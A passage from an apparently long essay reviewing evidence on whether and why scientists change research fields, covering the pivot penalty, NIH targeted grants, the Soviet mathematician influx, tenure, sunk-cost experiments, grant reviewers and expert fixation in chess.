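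### Generalists and specialists

Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, asked whether every scientist becomes less disruptive with age. They took 49 million papers by 3 million scientists, published between 1900 and 2020, and measured how quickly each scientist entered new fields:

*F* ∼ *N*^*β*

The number of fields a scientist has published in, *F*, grows with the number of papers, *N*, as *F* ∝ *N*^*β*, so a higher *β* means faster movement into new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, had a *β* of 0.72, while the particle physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had one of 0.23. If both started with one field, Simon would have published in about 28 fields after a hundred papers and Abbiendi in about 3. Lin and colleagues called the quarter of scientists with the highest *β* generalists and the quarter with the lowest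 specialists.

Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance that a paper was in the most disruptive 5 percent fell with career age in every group. It fell less among generalists, whose late-career papers were about as likely to be in that top 5 percent as specialists' early-career papers. Generalists also published fewer papers a year and worked alone more often.

This result depends on the same disputed index, which may favour generalists for reasons unrelated to innovation. People who write alone cite fewer references, as Huang and Xie found, and shorter reference lists raise the score. Carrying an idea from one field to another also raises the score. If Simon brings an economic idea into psychology, the psychologists who cite him have little reason to cite the economists he drew on, so *j* stays low even if he has not displaced anyone's work.

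The direction of cause is also unclear. *β* covers the whole career, so a scientist who is still entering new fields at 60 counts as a generalist partly because of those late moves. A better test would calculate *β* from the first ten years and see whether it predicts moves into new fields over the next thirty.

One of their findings, which does not use the index, is that generalists' most-cited references date from later in their careers than specialists' do. This suggests that generalists are less tied to what they read as students, but the pattern is nearly automatic for someone who changes fields, because a newcomer has to learn a new literature.

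### What is left without the index

Without the disruption index, there is no good evidence that scientists overturn established ideas less often as they age, or that generalists escape this decline. There is still evidence that scientists cite gradually older work as they age. There is also some evidence on what they write about, which is more directly relevant to whether they change topic.

Mikko Packalen of the University of Waterloo and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford studied which scientists take up new terms in biomedical papers. According to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015), they used a program to find the most common phrases of one to three words in titles and abstracts, and the date each first appeared. Scientists were significantly more likely to take up new terms in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers than later.

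Their data covered more than 20 million papers over seventy years, according to Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015), so the result does not come from one unusual generation. They also found that senior researchers were more likely to publish on new topics when supervising a younger scientist. Perhaps the student brings the idea, or the senior scientist gives the risky project to the student. In either case, the older scientist can enter a new area without fully retraining.

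Packalen and Bhattacharya counted only terms that became common, so they could not see who took up ideas that failed. If young scientists adopt new ideas more readily whether they are good or bad, their lead in adopting successful ones may reflect enthusiasm as much as judgement.

In a 2022 draft, Cui and colleagues measured *persistence*, meaning how closely a scientist's new papers resemble their earlier ones. For 566,369 scientists, they calculated the share of one year's topics that recurred the next year. The share rose with career age and then levelled off, so most of the narrowing seems to happen before the late career. Some of the rise may be an effect of output, because scientists who publish more papers a year cover more topics and will repeat more of them by chance.

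Older scientists' papers also covered fewer of the most popular topics in their fields. Fewer new topics appeared each year in fields with a larger share of scientists past a career age of twenty, and these fields usually aged before they slowed down. That order is consistent with older scientists slowing a field down, but a funding cut could produce the same order if the field first stopped hiring young people and later stopped opening new topics.

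In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng and colleagues (2019) grouped each scientist's papers into topics by their shared references. They found that scientists now switch topics more often than earlier generations did. Those who switched often early in their careers published less overall, while those who switched often later published more. The later-career result could mean that established expertise makes switching safer, or that heads of large laboratories publish a great deal and can run several topics at once. At every career stage, however, frequent switchers received fewer citations per paper.

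## What changing field costs and what makes scientists do it

Scientists who frequently change fields receive fewer citations per paper. This may be because moving harms the work, or because people whose work is already doing badly are the ones who keep moving. To separate these explanations, researchers need to measure how far each paper strays from its author's earlier work and find moves triggered by something outside the scientist's own career.

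### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) did both in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, a study in *Nature* of 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million American patents. They call work that departs from its author's earlier work a *pivot* and give it a size between 0 and 1. For a paper, they count how often it cites each journal and how often the author's papers from the previous three years did so. If *A* is the list of earlier counts and *B* the list of new ones,

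pivot = 1 − (*A* · *B*) ÷ (|*A*| × |*B*|)

The part after the minus sign is the *cosine similarity* of the two lists. It is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common.

Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cite three journals 3, 4 and 0 times, and the new paper cites them 0, 4 and 3 times. Multiplying the counts journal by journal and adding gives 0 + 16 + 0 = 16. Each list has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 16 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.64 and the pivot is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the new paper had cited only the third journal, the pivot would have been 1. Three real researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 had pivots of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95. For patents, the calculation uses technology classes instead of journals.

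The measure is crude in places. A statistician who helps with one paper on heart disease is recorded as making a large pivot without having changed field, while a geologist who changes her mind about continental drift but keeps citing the same journals is recorded as making almost none. Mistakes in matching papers to people could also create false pivots. To check for this, Hill and colleagues used CVs and similar records to verify 158 papers attributed to ten randomly chosen authors with pivots above 0.95. They confirmed the large majority of the papers, including all ten large pivots.

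A paper counted as a *hit* if its citations put it in the top 5 percent for its field and year. Among the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4 percent were hits. The share fell steadily with distance from that work, to 2.2 percent among the furthest papers, a decline called the *pivot penalty*. Papers with large pivots were also harder to publish, and patents showed a similar decline (Nature Asia, 2025).

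The human-capital account predicts such a penalty. Benjamin Jones, one of Hill's co-authors, has argued that the burden of knowledge is growing, which should make the penalty larger. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that the penalty has grown over time.

The penalty also appears at every career stage, so a decline in older scientists' ability to learn cannot be its main cause. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of doctoral admissions, found that applicants who tried to change discipline were at a disadvantage even before they had professional networks or reputations to give up. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. These findings are evidence against the simplest version of the human-capital account, on which beginners like Okafor should face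 almost no penalty. A recommendation from someone who published in the target discipline removed about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions, so some of the penalty may come from other people's doubts about newcomers. But an applicant with such a letter has probably worked with its writer, and may be better prepared.

### Sudden reasons to move

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers in many subjects a reason to change field at the same time, whatever the state of their careers. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers from 2020 with the name of the disease or the virus in the title or abstract. These papers generally had more impact than others because so many people wanted information about the virus. But among them, impact still fell sharply the further their authors had moved from their earlier research.

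This makes it less likely that the penalty only reflects scientists changing field because their work was going badly, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers still chose whether to write about the virus and what to write. For example, an orthodontist's survey of how lockdown affected her patients would have been a large pivot and would probably have attracted few citations from virologists, even if she did it well.

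The pandemic drew scientists to a new subject. Hill and colleagues also studied events that push scientists out of an old one, using retractions, which are journals' withdrawals of papers found to be unreliable. A retraction can undermine the work of researchers who had been building on the paper. Hill and colleagues compared these researchers with similar ones whose sources had not been retracted, and again found a penalty for moving away. Researchers who move because of a retraction may have less time to choose a new subject carefully than those who move voluntarily, so the penalty for a planned move could be smaller.

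### Doubts about the measure

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes open evaluations of research, obtained one review of the working paper before *Nature* published the study. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the work but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journal preferences might explain some of the results, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

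Kao and Reinstein mention no reply, but the supplement to the *Nature* article is relevant to the last doubt. In it, Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 154 fields instead of 40,225 journals. Moves look smaller with these broader categories, and only 5 percent of papers have a pivot above 0.5, but the penalty remains.

A more serious difficulty is that the rewards of a move can come years later. Suppose a chemist moves into neuroscience in 2000. Her first paper there has a pivot close to 1 and few people notice it. By 2004 all her recent papers are in neuroscience, so a hit that year counts as a small pivot and raises the average for people who stay put. The method therefore counts her later success as a result of staying, and only the weak early years as a result of moving. Hill and colleagues also compared each paper with everything its author had written before, and the penalty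 persisted. That comparison reduces the problem without removing it, because the chemist's early neuroscience papers still count as earlier work and shrink her later pivots.

*Become a better you* (2021) followed scientists' citations for longer and found the opposite correlation. It compared each scientist's early papers with their later ones, and those who had moved further were more likely to have gained citations. One reason may be that scientists move to fashionable fields, where everyone gets more citations. Suppose a researcher moves from a field where the average paper gets 4 citations to one where it gets 20, and her own papers go from 4 citations to 10. Compared with her earlier work, her impact has more than doubled. Hill and colleagues would compare her with others in her new field and find her well below average.

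The correlation shows that a paper can do worse than others in its new field while its author does better than before. It doesn't show that moving helped these scientists, because those whose early papers did badly had more reason to leave and more room to improve.

### Why the average does not condemn the move

Even if movers do worse on average, moving was a mistake only if the same people would have done better by staying, and comparing near and distant papers cannot show whether they would have. A scientist whose field is declining might have a 3 percent chance of a hit if she stays and a 4 percent chance if she moves. She is right to move, although both chances are below the overall rate of 5 percent. After deep learning arrived, staying put hurt machine learning researchers.

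Under the break-even rule, a scientist who sensibly changes fields expects to do worse for some years at first. Hill and colleagues' result is evidence of how much worse, but finding out whether the change was worthwhile would require following her to the end of her career.

A research community may also gain from moves that do not benefit the mover. In a pandemic, there are not enough epidemiologists, so a physicist who models the spread of a virus well may be useful even if a lifelong epidemiologist would have written a better paper. Academica reports that *Nature*'s editors thought the penalty needed addressing and wanted science to encourage and reward people who explore new fields. Rewards could compensate scientists for the risk but would not supply the missing expertise. If lost expertise causes most of the penalty, time and money for retraining would help more than rewards.

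### How much money it takes

The economist Kyle Myers used American grant records to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. The NIH normally funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues *requests for applications*, which set aside money for research on a named topic. Scientists must then decide whether the money justifies leaving their current work. According to the American Council on Science and Health, the records covered 2002 to 2009, and Myers measured how close each scientist already was to a request by how much of the request's terminology appeared in the abstracts of their earlier papers.

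Scientists' decisions to apply for a fund depended much more on how close it was to their existing work than on its size, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Myers's working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year.

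Myers's scientists wanted a quadrupled budget for a small change, which is a lot compared with what the human-capital account would suggest. In the earlier example, Lind needed only about a fifth of his normal yearly output for three years to make up for a complete change of field six years before retirement.

The two are not quite comparable, however. Research money pays for staff and equipment and is not personal income, and a second million is probably worth less to a small laboratory than the first. The scientist can also apply for an ordinary grant to continue the old work, so a targeted grant has to be more attractive than that. Both factors raise the grant money needed to prompt a move, even if retraining is not especially hard. The estimate could also reflect other things, such as a preference for one's own subject, and Myers's method does not separate these explanations.

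In the 2018 draft of *The Elasticity of Science*, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked about equal. The published version (Myers, 2020) found that the extra cost of targeted research might be more than offset, because more productive scientists went after the targeted grants. This is a reason to be careful about saying that scientists "resist" changing fields, since some of the most productive did respond to an offer, provided that it was large or close to what they already did.

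### Mathematicians and the Soviet influx

Competition can make a scientist's existing field less attractive, which should have the same effect as making a new one more attractive. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand mathematicians emigrated, about a tenth of the country's total, and around a third of them settled in the United States. They were concentrated in particular subjects, such as differential equations, which accounted for almost 18 percent of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but only about 5 percent of American ones. An American who took up differential equations in 1980 could not have known that the subject would soon be crowded.

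In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) used the influx of Soviet mathematicians to study who changes field. They called the ten largest Soviet fields "Soviet-style" and sorted American mathematicians by whether their first paper was in one of them. For those who had started in Soviet-style fields, the chance that a later paper was in another kind of field rose from 30 to 35 percent before the influx to about 50 percent by 2005. Mathematicians who had started elsewhere wrote about a fifth of their later papers in Soviet-style fields, and this share did not increase after the émigrés arrived. After adjusting for experience and individual differences, the Soviet-style group's rate of moving rose by about 12 percentage points relative to the others.

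The émigrés did not cause all of this shift. Mathematicians in other countries moved away from the same fields by about 9 points, although fewer émigrés arrived there relative to the existing community. The gap between the two groups in Borjas and Doran's figures implies that the influx caused about 7.5 points of the American shift, provided the underlying trend was the same in America as in the rest of the world.

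The direction of the movement fits the human-capital account. The newcomers' ideas could have made the crowded fields more productive, and if this had mattered most, mathematicians would have moved towards those fields. They moved away instead, evidently because most Americans judged that they would lose more to the competition than they would gain from the ideas.

Borjas and Doran also recorded how long moves took. The typical gap between two papers in Soviet-style fields was about nine months. For mathematicians from those fields, the gap before a first paper in another kind of field was 2.3 years if the paper came out before 1992 and 5.1 years if it came out afterwards. This may be the best available measurement of how long changing fields interrupts publication. But the gap may have led to the move rather than resulted from it, as Borjas and Doran acknowledge, if mathematicians looked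 for another field after they stopped getting results in a crowded one. Many people trying to enter the same fields at once could also have lengthened the wait.

Beginners could avoid the crowded fields without having to switch from one field to another. The share of new American mathematicians whose first paper was in a Soviet-style field fell from about 33 percent in 1989 to about 22 percent in 2007. Part of this decline was worldwide, but the American share fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the share among newcomers abroad. The young led the move away from old subjects, as Planck would have expected, but they did so because the subjects had become harder to make a living in, and no theory had been refuted.

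The most productive mathematicians mostly stayed in their fields. The influx's effect on whether mathematicians entered a new kind of field shrank as their earlier output rose, and reached zero at about 3.5 papers a year, a rate that only the top 1 percent achieved. When productive mathematicians did move, their delays were shorter, which suggests that moving was easier for them. Borjas and Doran therefore think they stayed because they gained the most from having the Soviet mathematicians as colleagues, not because they had too much invested to leave. If so, the stars who stayed were also responding to the influx, and had correctly seen that it affected them differently.

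### Prizes and tenure

If security makes scientists more willing to change fields, as in the example of Ruiz and Lind, winning a major prize should too. Borjas and Doran tested this in a separate study of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, which goes only to people under 40. They compared medallists with contenders, who had won other major prizes but not the medal. The two groups published at similar rates until the medal. Afterwards the medallists published less and began working on unfamiliar topics, and Borjas and Doran attributed roughly half of the drop in output to the change of topics.

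The choice of contenders probably exaggerates the drop. Some had won the Abel or Wolf prizes, which typically go to mathematicians well past 40 and may reward work from later in life, so anyone whose output had collapsed at 45 was less likely to be included. This matters less for the finding about topics, although some contenders may have stayed productive because they did not change topics.

The simplest human-capital account has difficulty explaining why medallists change fields. Few people have deeper expertise in their field, so a medallist who cared only about output would have little reason to leave. To explain their moves, the account must also assume that scientists want to satisfy their curiosity and that they indulge it more once they no longer have to prove themselves. If medallists worried about their reputations, it did not stop them, perhaps because they would keep the medal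 even if their work in another subject failed.

Tenure gives similar security to far more people. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who won tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before the decision to five years after. They grouped each person's papers into topics by shared references. About two thirds took up at least one new topic after tenure and about a third dropped an old one, but almost nobody abandoned all their earlier topics.

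Working on a new topic alongside an old one makes sense under the break-even rule when the new field's yield is uncertain. If Ruiz spent a fifth of her time on a new field, her early losses and later gains would both be a fifth as large, so she would break even at the same time as if she had switched completely. But she would lose much less if the field turned out to be poor.

After tenure, researchers in all 15 disciplines published fewer papers on their pre-tenure topics. In laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, papers on new topics made up the difference and total output held steady, but in mathematics, economics and several other subjects without large laboratories, total output fell. This could be because laboratory heads have students and junior researchers who can do much of the learning, which would fit Packalen and Bhattacharya's finding that senior scientists more often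 enter new areas when supervising a younger scientist.

After tenure, papers also drew on more unusual combinations of earlier research, and a smaller share of them were hits. Academics may have been taking more risks, or they may have become less careful. One comparison favours the first explanation. Among the roughly 5,000 academics who started a new topic after tenure, papers on the new topic were more often hits than papers from the same years that continued an old one. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that the old topics were yielding diminishing returns.

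This result seems to contradict the pivot penalty because the two studies count different things. Tripodi and colleagues treated a single unconnected paper as an isolated topic, so a scientist who gave up after one failed attempt at something new would not count as having started a new topic. Their comparison therefore leaves out many of the unsuccessful moves that Hill and colleagues included. It indicates that established scientists who got a new topic going were usually right to continue with it, but it provides very little evidence about the odds of getting one going.

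### Security and seniority

Tripodi and colleagues could partly separate the effect of job security from that of age because the academics they studied won tenure anywhere from 6 to 14 years after the doctorate. Whatever the interval, output rose until about the year before tenure and then stopped rising. Comparable graduates who worked in Europe or in government laboratories showed no such break. The timing of the change therefore seems to depend on the tenure contract rather than on years since the doctorate.

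The evidence that tenure affects exploration is weaker. The use of unusual combinations rose gradually across the eleven years, with no obvious jump at tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues call this evidence correlational. The comparison groups help with output, but they do not show how many academics would have found a new topic in any five years, with or without tenure, so two thirds may be close to the normal rate.

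The response to the Soviet influx is also evidence that job security makes scientists less likely to change fields. Among mathematicians who had started in Soviet-style fields, those who probably had tenure were 3.5 percentage points less likely than others to respond to the influx by entering a new kind of field. Tenure made no detectable difference on Borjas and Doran's other measure, the chance that any given paper was outside its author's original kind of field.

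Two features of the method weaken this result as evidence about security. Borjas and Doran did not know who had tenure, so they assumed that anyone who had been publishing for at least ten years by 1992 had it. The "tenured" group was therefore older, with more expertise to lose and fewer years to benefit from a move, so the human-capital account would predict less movement even if tenure had no effect. Borjas and Doran also stopped counting mathematicians in this measure once they had entered the other kind of field. Many of the veterans who remained had already passed up ten or twenty years of chances to move, so they were probably less inclined to move than the average veteran.

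The two situations may also differ in whether moving or staying is riskier. A secure job protects a scientist from the consequences of a failed move, but also from the consequences of staying in a crowded field. A young mathematician in differential equations in 1993 might have had to change subject to find a post at all, while a tenured colleague could publish half as much as before and keep their job. Security should therefore make scientists more willing to change fields when the main risk is in moving, and less willing when it is in staying.

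On this reading, simple resistance is a poor explanation for why senior scientists stay in their fields. Medallists could have stayed with their original subject but often did not. Most of Tripodi's newly tenured academics took on new topics, though almost none left their field completely. Someone who counted only complete departures might therefore conclude that tenure makes academics immobile.

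## Surveys and experiments on how experts judge unfamiliar ideas

Publication records show which topics scientists took up after tenure or a prize, but not what they thought of the ideas they turned down. Researchers can ask scientists directly, or run experiments that assign ideas to judges at random, so that differences in scores reflect the judges and not the ideas. The drawback of both methods is that scientists can rate an idea highly without committing to spend years working on it.

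### Scientists rate ideas from AI

The largest survey of this kind asked scientists about research ideas that AI systems had generated from the scientists' own papers. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, began with 121,640 recent preprints, 68 percent in biology, 20 percent in medicine, 9 percent in social science and 3 percent in chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypothesis. In their example, the puzzle is why small loans to groups are repaid at higher rates than loans to individuals, and the author's hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure one another.

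Bao and colleagues then gave 26 language models the puzzle and the background, but not the hypothesis, and asked them to propose hypotheses. Each author received five of these, chosen to differ from one another, and scored each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The authors then scored how likely they were to study each one for a new paper.

Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part. Many dropped out at a test of whether they understood the scales, and 5,259 gave usable ratings, about 5 percent of those invited. These respondents were similar to nonrespondents in career age, output, citations and earlier use of AI, but nobody knows whether they had the same opinion of AI.

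The main analysis compares the ideas that one scientist rated with each other, so that generous and harsh markers do not distort it. In simplified form, the result is

willingness = 0.31 × probability + 0.13 × feasibility + 0.12 × novelty + 1.28 × similarity

where each quantity is the idea's difference from that scientist's average. Similarity is a computer's estimate of how close the idea is in meaning to the scientist's own hypothesis, with 1 meaning identical.

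One extra point for probability therefore raised willingness as much as two and a half extra points for novelty. The much larger figure for similarity is in different units, because it describes the change from an unrelated idea to an identical one. A more realistic difference of 0.3 in similarity between two ideas corresponds to about 0.4 points of willingness, the same as three points of novelty. Similar ideas also scored higher for probability and feasibility and lower for novelty. With these indirect effects included, a 0.3 difference raises willingness by roughly 0.7 points on the nine-point scale, a real but not overwhelming preference.

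The preference may not be a bias, because an author who has tested a hypothesis knows a good deal about whether similar hypotheses are true. In this survey, an idea was feasible if somebody could test it, even if the scientist judging it lacked the skills and equipment to do so. Part of the 1.28 could therefore be a sensible allowance for the difficulty of switching. Every idea was an answer to the scientist's own puzzle, so respondents did not have to consider leaving their field.

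### How much seniority mattered

Senior scientists were only slightly less willing to adopt the ideas. After allowing for how they rated the ideas, scientists at the top of their field for citations per year scored 0.16 points lower on willingness than those at the bottom. Citations measure standing rather than age, but Bao and colleagues' estimate using career age also implies a small difference, with someone with 40 years of experience about 0.08 points less willing than someone with five. James Evans, who is also a co-author of this survey, had said that older scientists "actively fight against" new ideas, but the survey's results hardly support that claim.

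Most of the difference came from social science, where the gap between the most and least cited scientists was 0.51 points, compared with 0.06 in biology, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.12 in medicine. Judging by the reported margins of error, the gaps outside social science could easily be zero, although Bao and colleagues conclude that senior scientists in every field are more sceptical. Among scientists with few citations, willingness did not differ detectably between fields.

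Senior social scientists may also have had good reason to be reluctant. Social scientists as a group rated the AI ideas less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than scientists in other fields did. Bao and colleagues suggest that language models do worst in fields with several competing interpretations and no consensus to imitate. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might produce ideas that rate higher.

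Seniority had no detectable effect on how scientists rated the ideas' quality. Highly cited scientists found them about as novel, feasible and probable as their colleagues did, but were slightly less keen to work on them. If habits of thought explained this reluctance, they should have lowered the quality ratings as well. A simpler explanation is that highly cited scientists already have more ideas than they can pursue.

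Distrust of AI is another possible explanation for the seniority effect. The questionnaire told scientists that AI had generated the hypotheses and warned that some might be deliberately weak. No one rated ideas from a human colleague for comparison. Some people who received an early version of the invitation replied with what Bao and colleagues call inappropriate messages, and others with praise and offers to collaborate. If distrust of AI is more common among senior scientists, it could produce the whole effect without any general resistance to new ideas. If the most distrustful senior scientists ignored the invitation, the survey understates the effect.

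Bao and colleagues found no relationship between how much work involving AI scientists had published and how willing they were. Publication count is a poor measure of attitude toward AI, though, because most of the participants had published almost nothing involving AI, and a biologist with no such papers may love or hate chatbots.

In an earlier survey, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 AI-generated ideas and gave about a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest, but again nobody asked them beforehand what they thought of AI. To separate distrust of AI from distrust of new ideas, researchers could show scientists the same ideas, randomly labelled "from a colleague" or "from AI".

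### Experiments on sunk costs

Sunk costs, unlike switching costs, should not affect a choice. Psychologists have mostly tested whether they do by asking students about hypothetical situations. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on research to build a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10 percent to finish. Other students read that an employee had proposed such a plane and that nothing had been spent yet, and only 10 of 60 would put $1 million into it.

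Raising that sum to $10 million, so that students would not imagine a cheap and inferior plane, did not change the split. But finishing the first project amounted to getting a $10 million plane for $1 million, and Arkes and Blumer never offered anyone that deal with nothing spent beforehand. Some of the 41 may have thought a plane at a tenth of the price was worth having. A scientist near the end of a long project is in the same position, with most of a result and little left to do, and has a good reason to finish.

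Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions is closer to the case of a scientist who has just learned a method. Of 64 students who imagined having recently bought new delivery trucks, 49 agreed to buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent printing press for $10,000. Of 81 who imagined having just bought a new press, only 43 agreed. In both cases, the competitor's press would outperform the one they had by the same proportion. Arkes and Blumer attribute the difference to people not wanting to appear wasteful. Spending also seems to affect beliefs. Students who imagined having sunk money into the radar-proof plane put its chance of financial success at 41 percent, compared with 34 percent among those who hadn't.

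Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. They randomly assigned buyers of theatre season tickets to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 4.1 tickets each, and both discount groups used about 3.3. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. The evidence is weak because the study had only 54 people, and because the $2 and $7 discounts had about the same effect, which is odd if the amount spent is what matters. If the effect does fade within months, a doctorate finished twenty years ago should affect a scientist's willingness to change fields less than a grant from last year.

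Later work mostly supports the sunk cost effect for money. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation*, Wang and Keil (2005) pooled laboratory experiments on failing projects and found a large average effect, though it varied between experiments by more than chance would explain. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell had people earn a lottery ticket by doing a task, then offered to exchange it for a strictly better one. About 23 percent kept the worse ticket, but the tendency to overvalue what one owns accounted for roughly a third of that.

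The evidence for a sunk-cost effect is weaker for effort than for money, and effort is most of what a scientist invests in a field. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to reproduce a 2009 experiment on investments of effort alone, all of which failed. These failures concern only one experiment and don't affect the plane and theatre-ticket results, but they mean that Hana's fifteen years in crystallography may do less to keep her there than fifteen years of payments would.

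Arkes and Blumer found that studying economics did not make students less prone to the sunk cost effect. They asked students to choose between a ski trip they would enjoy more and another that had cost them more. About a third of each group chose the costlier trip, whether they had never studied economics, had taken a course, or were taking an economics class that had covered sunk costs that semester. Ronayne and colleagues found that people who score well on tests of reflective thinking are less prone to the effect. Arkes and Blumer surveyed only college students, so their results cannot show whether the effect grows or shrinks with age.

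None of these experiments tested scientists choosing research topics. The radar-proof plane was described as a research project but involved no research, and the students deciding its future had no plane-building skills to lose.

### Reviewers and grant proposals

A grant competition that researchers turned into an experiment provides better evidence about working scientists. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with an American medical school that was inviting proposals on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 of its researchers, some specialists in these diseases and some not, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals, who else was reviewing them, or what scores the others gave.

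Random assignment matters because reviewers who choose their own proposals may pick the good ones in their own area. Boudreau and colleagues could compare the scores that reviewers close to a proposal's topic and reviewers distant from it gave the same proposal. They measured closeness by how well the proposal's subject headings matched those of the reviewer's papers.

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Scores fell linearly with closeness, even among the closest proposals, and the closest scored about one point lower than the most distant on a ten-point scale. They think specialists notice more flaws. If reviewers had been marking down competitors, they should have been especially harsh on close proposals that were also novel, but the study found no sign of this. The effect did not differ by the reviewer's seniority or years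 since graduation.

This seems to conflict with scientists' preference for AI ideas like their own, but the two groups were judging different things. A scientist choosing what to work on benefits from being able to do the work, while a reviewer predicting how a stranger's project will affect patients does not. The reviewers were also comparing subjects, while the scientists in the AI survey were comparing answers to one puzzle. An oncologist may well give low scores to most proposals about tumours and still prefer her own theory of them.

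In real committees the result can be the opposite. Boudreau and colleagues discuss a study by Li of panels at the National Institutes of Health, which found that proposals citing the panel's members were more likely to win funding. Panel members know who the applicants are and argue about them in a meeting, so friendship and reputation can influence the decision more.

Novel proposals also scored lower. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its subject headings had never appeared together in PubMed. The most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for the applicant's record and the proposal's length and topic. Nearly all of this drop came from the most novel fifth, and among the less novel proposals a little more novelty raised the score.

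Here the experiment loses its main advantage, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The most novel proposals may have been worse, and the competition did not track their outcomes, so the reviewers could have been right. The estimate also uses only the 689 reviews, out of 2,130, that covered proposals from inside the university.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that outsiders are hindered more by proposing unusual combinations of ideas than by reviewers protecting their own territory. The newcomers who entered subfields after a star scientist died often applied methods from elsewhere to the central questions. Reviewers could mark down that kind of proposal both for being close to their own interests and for combining things that nobody had combined before. But the reviewers were not deciding whether to change their own research, so their scores can show what might keep others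 out of a field, but not why the reviewers stay in theirs.

### Chess players who miss the better move

Experts may also stay with a familiar approach because it stops them from noticing a better one, which psychologists call the *Einstellung effect*. In the classic experiment, Abraham Luchins gave people several water-measuring puzzles that all had the same long solution. Most participants then failed to notice that later puzzles had a short one.

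Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested whether real expertise has this effect. They showed chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. It contained a famous five-move sequence that every serious player learns, the smothered mate, and a less familiar win in three moves. Players who missed the short win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible but left the short win available. Weaker players saw only this second position. The figures are the percentages who found the short win:

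| Players, strongest first | Both wins possible | Only the short win possible | Other experts' guess for the first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grandmasters** | 100 | not tested | no guess |
| **International masters** | 50 | 100 | 86 |
| **Masters** | 18 | 100 | 74 |
| **Candidate masters** | 0 | 100 | 59 |
| **Strong club players** | not tested | 63 | no guess |
| **Middling club players** | not tested | 13 | no guess |
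| **Average club players** | not tested | 0 | no guess |

Seeing a familiar solution reduced chess masters' performance to about the level of middling club players. The players looked for a shorter solution, but those who failed to find one gave up after eight or nine seconds, about as long as the successful players needed. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, explain why searching did not help. Eye movements showed that players kept looking at the parts of the board relevant to their first idea, even when they believed they were considering alternatives.

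This is good evidence that the habits of thought discussed earlier exist and that experts underestimate them. But the effect weakened steadily as expertise grew, though the groups were small, with only six grandmasters. Bilalić and colleagues also tried weaker players on the first position, and all of them missed the short win too, so no beginner saw what an expert had missed.

Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment in which Frensch and Sternberg altered the rules of bridge. Deep changes to the game's structure disrupted experts' play more than novices', though the experts still played better. In terms of the Ruiz example, the veterans lost part of their advantage over newcomers but kept the rest.

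In the chess problem, the familiar solution worked, so the players had no sign that they were missing a better one. Scientists' fixation on an old approach should likewise be strongest while it still produces papers.

The players also had to find the better solution by themselves within seconds, whereas Planck's opponents had years to consider his arguments. A master who overlooks a three-move win would presumably accept it as soon as someone pointed it out, so fixation better explains why incumbents fail to think of a new approach than why they reject one.

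## Machine learning researchers after the rise of deep learning

From 2013, machine learning researchers could read about deep learning every year in the proceedings of their own conferences, whereas the chess players had to find the shorter win themselves. Many researchers who had built careers on older methods kept publishing there, so their papers show how far each moved toward deep learning and how the work fared.

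### What changed in 2012

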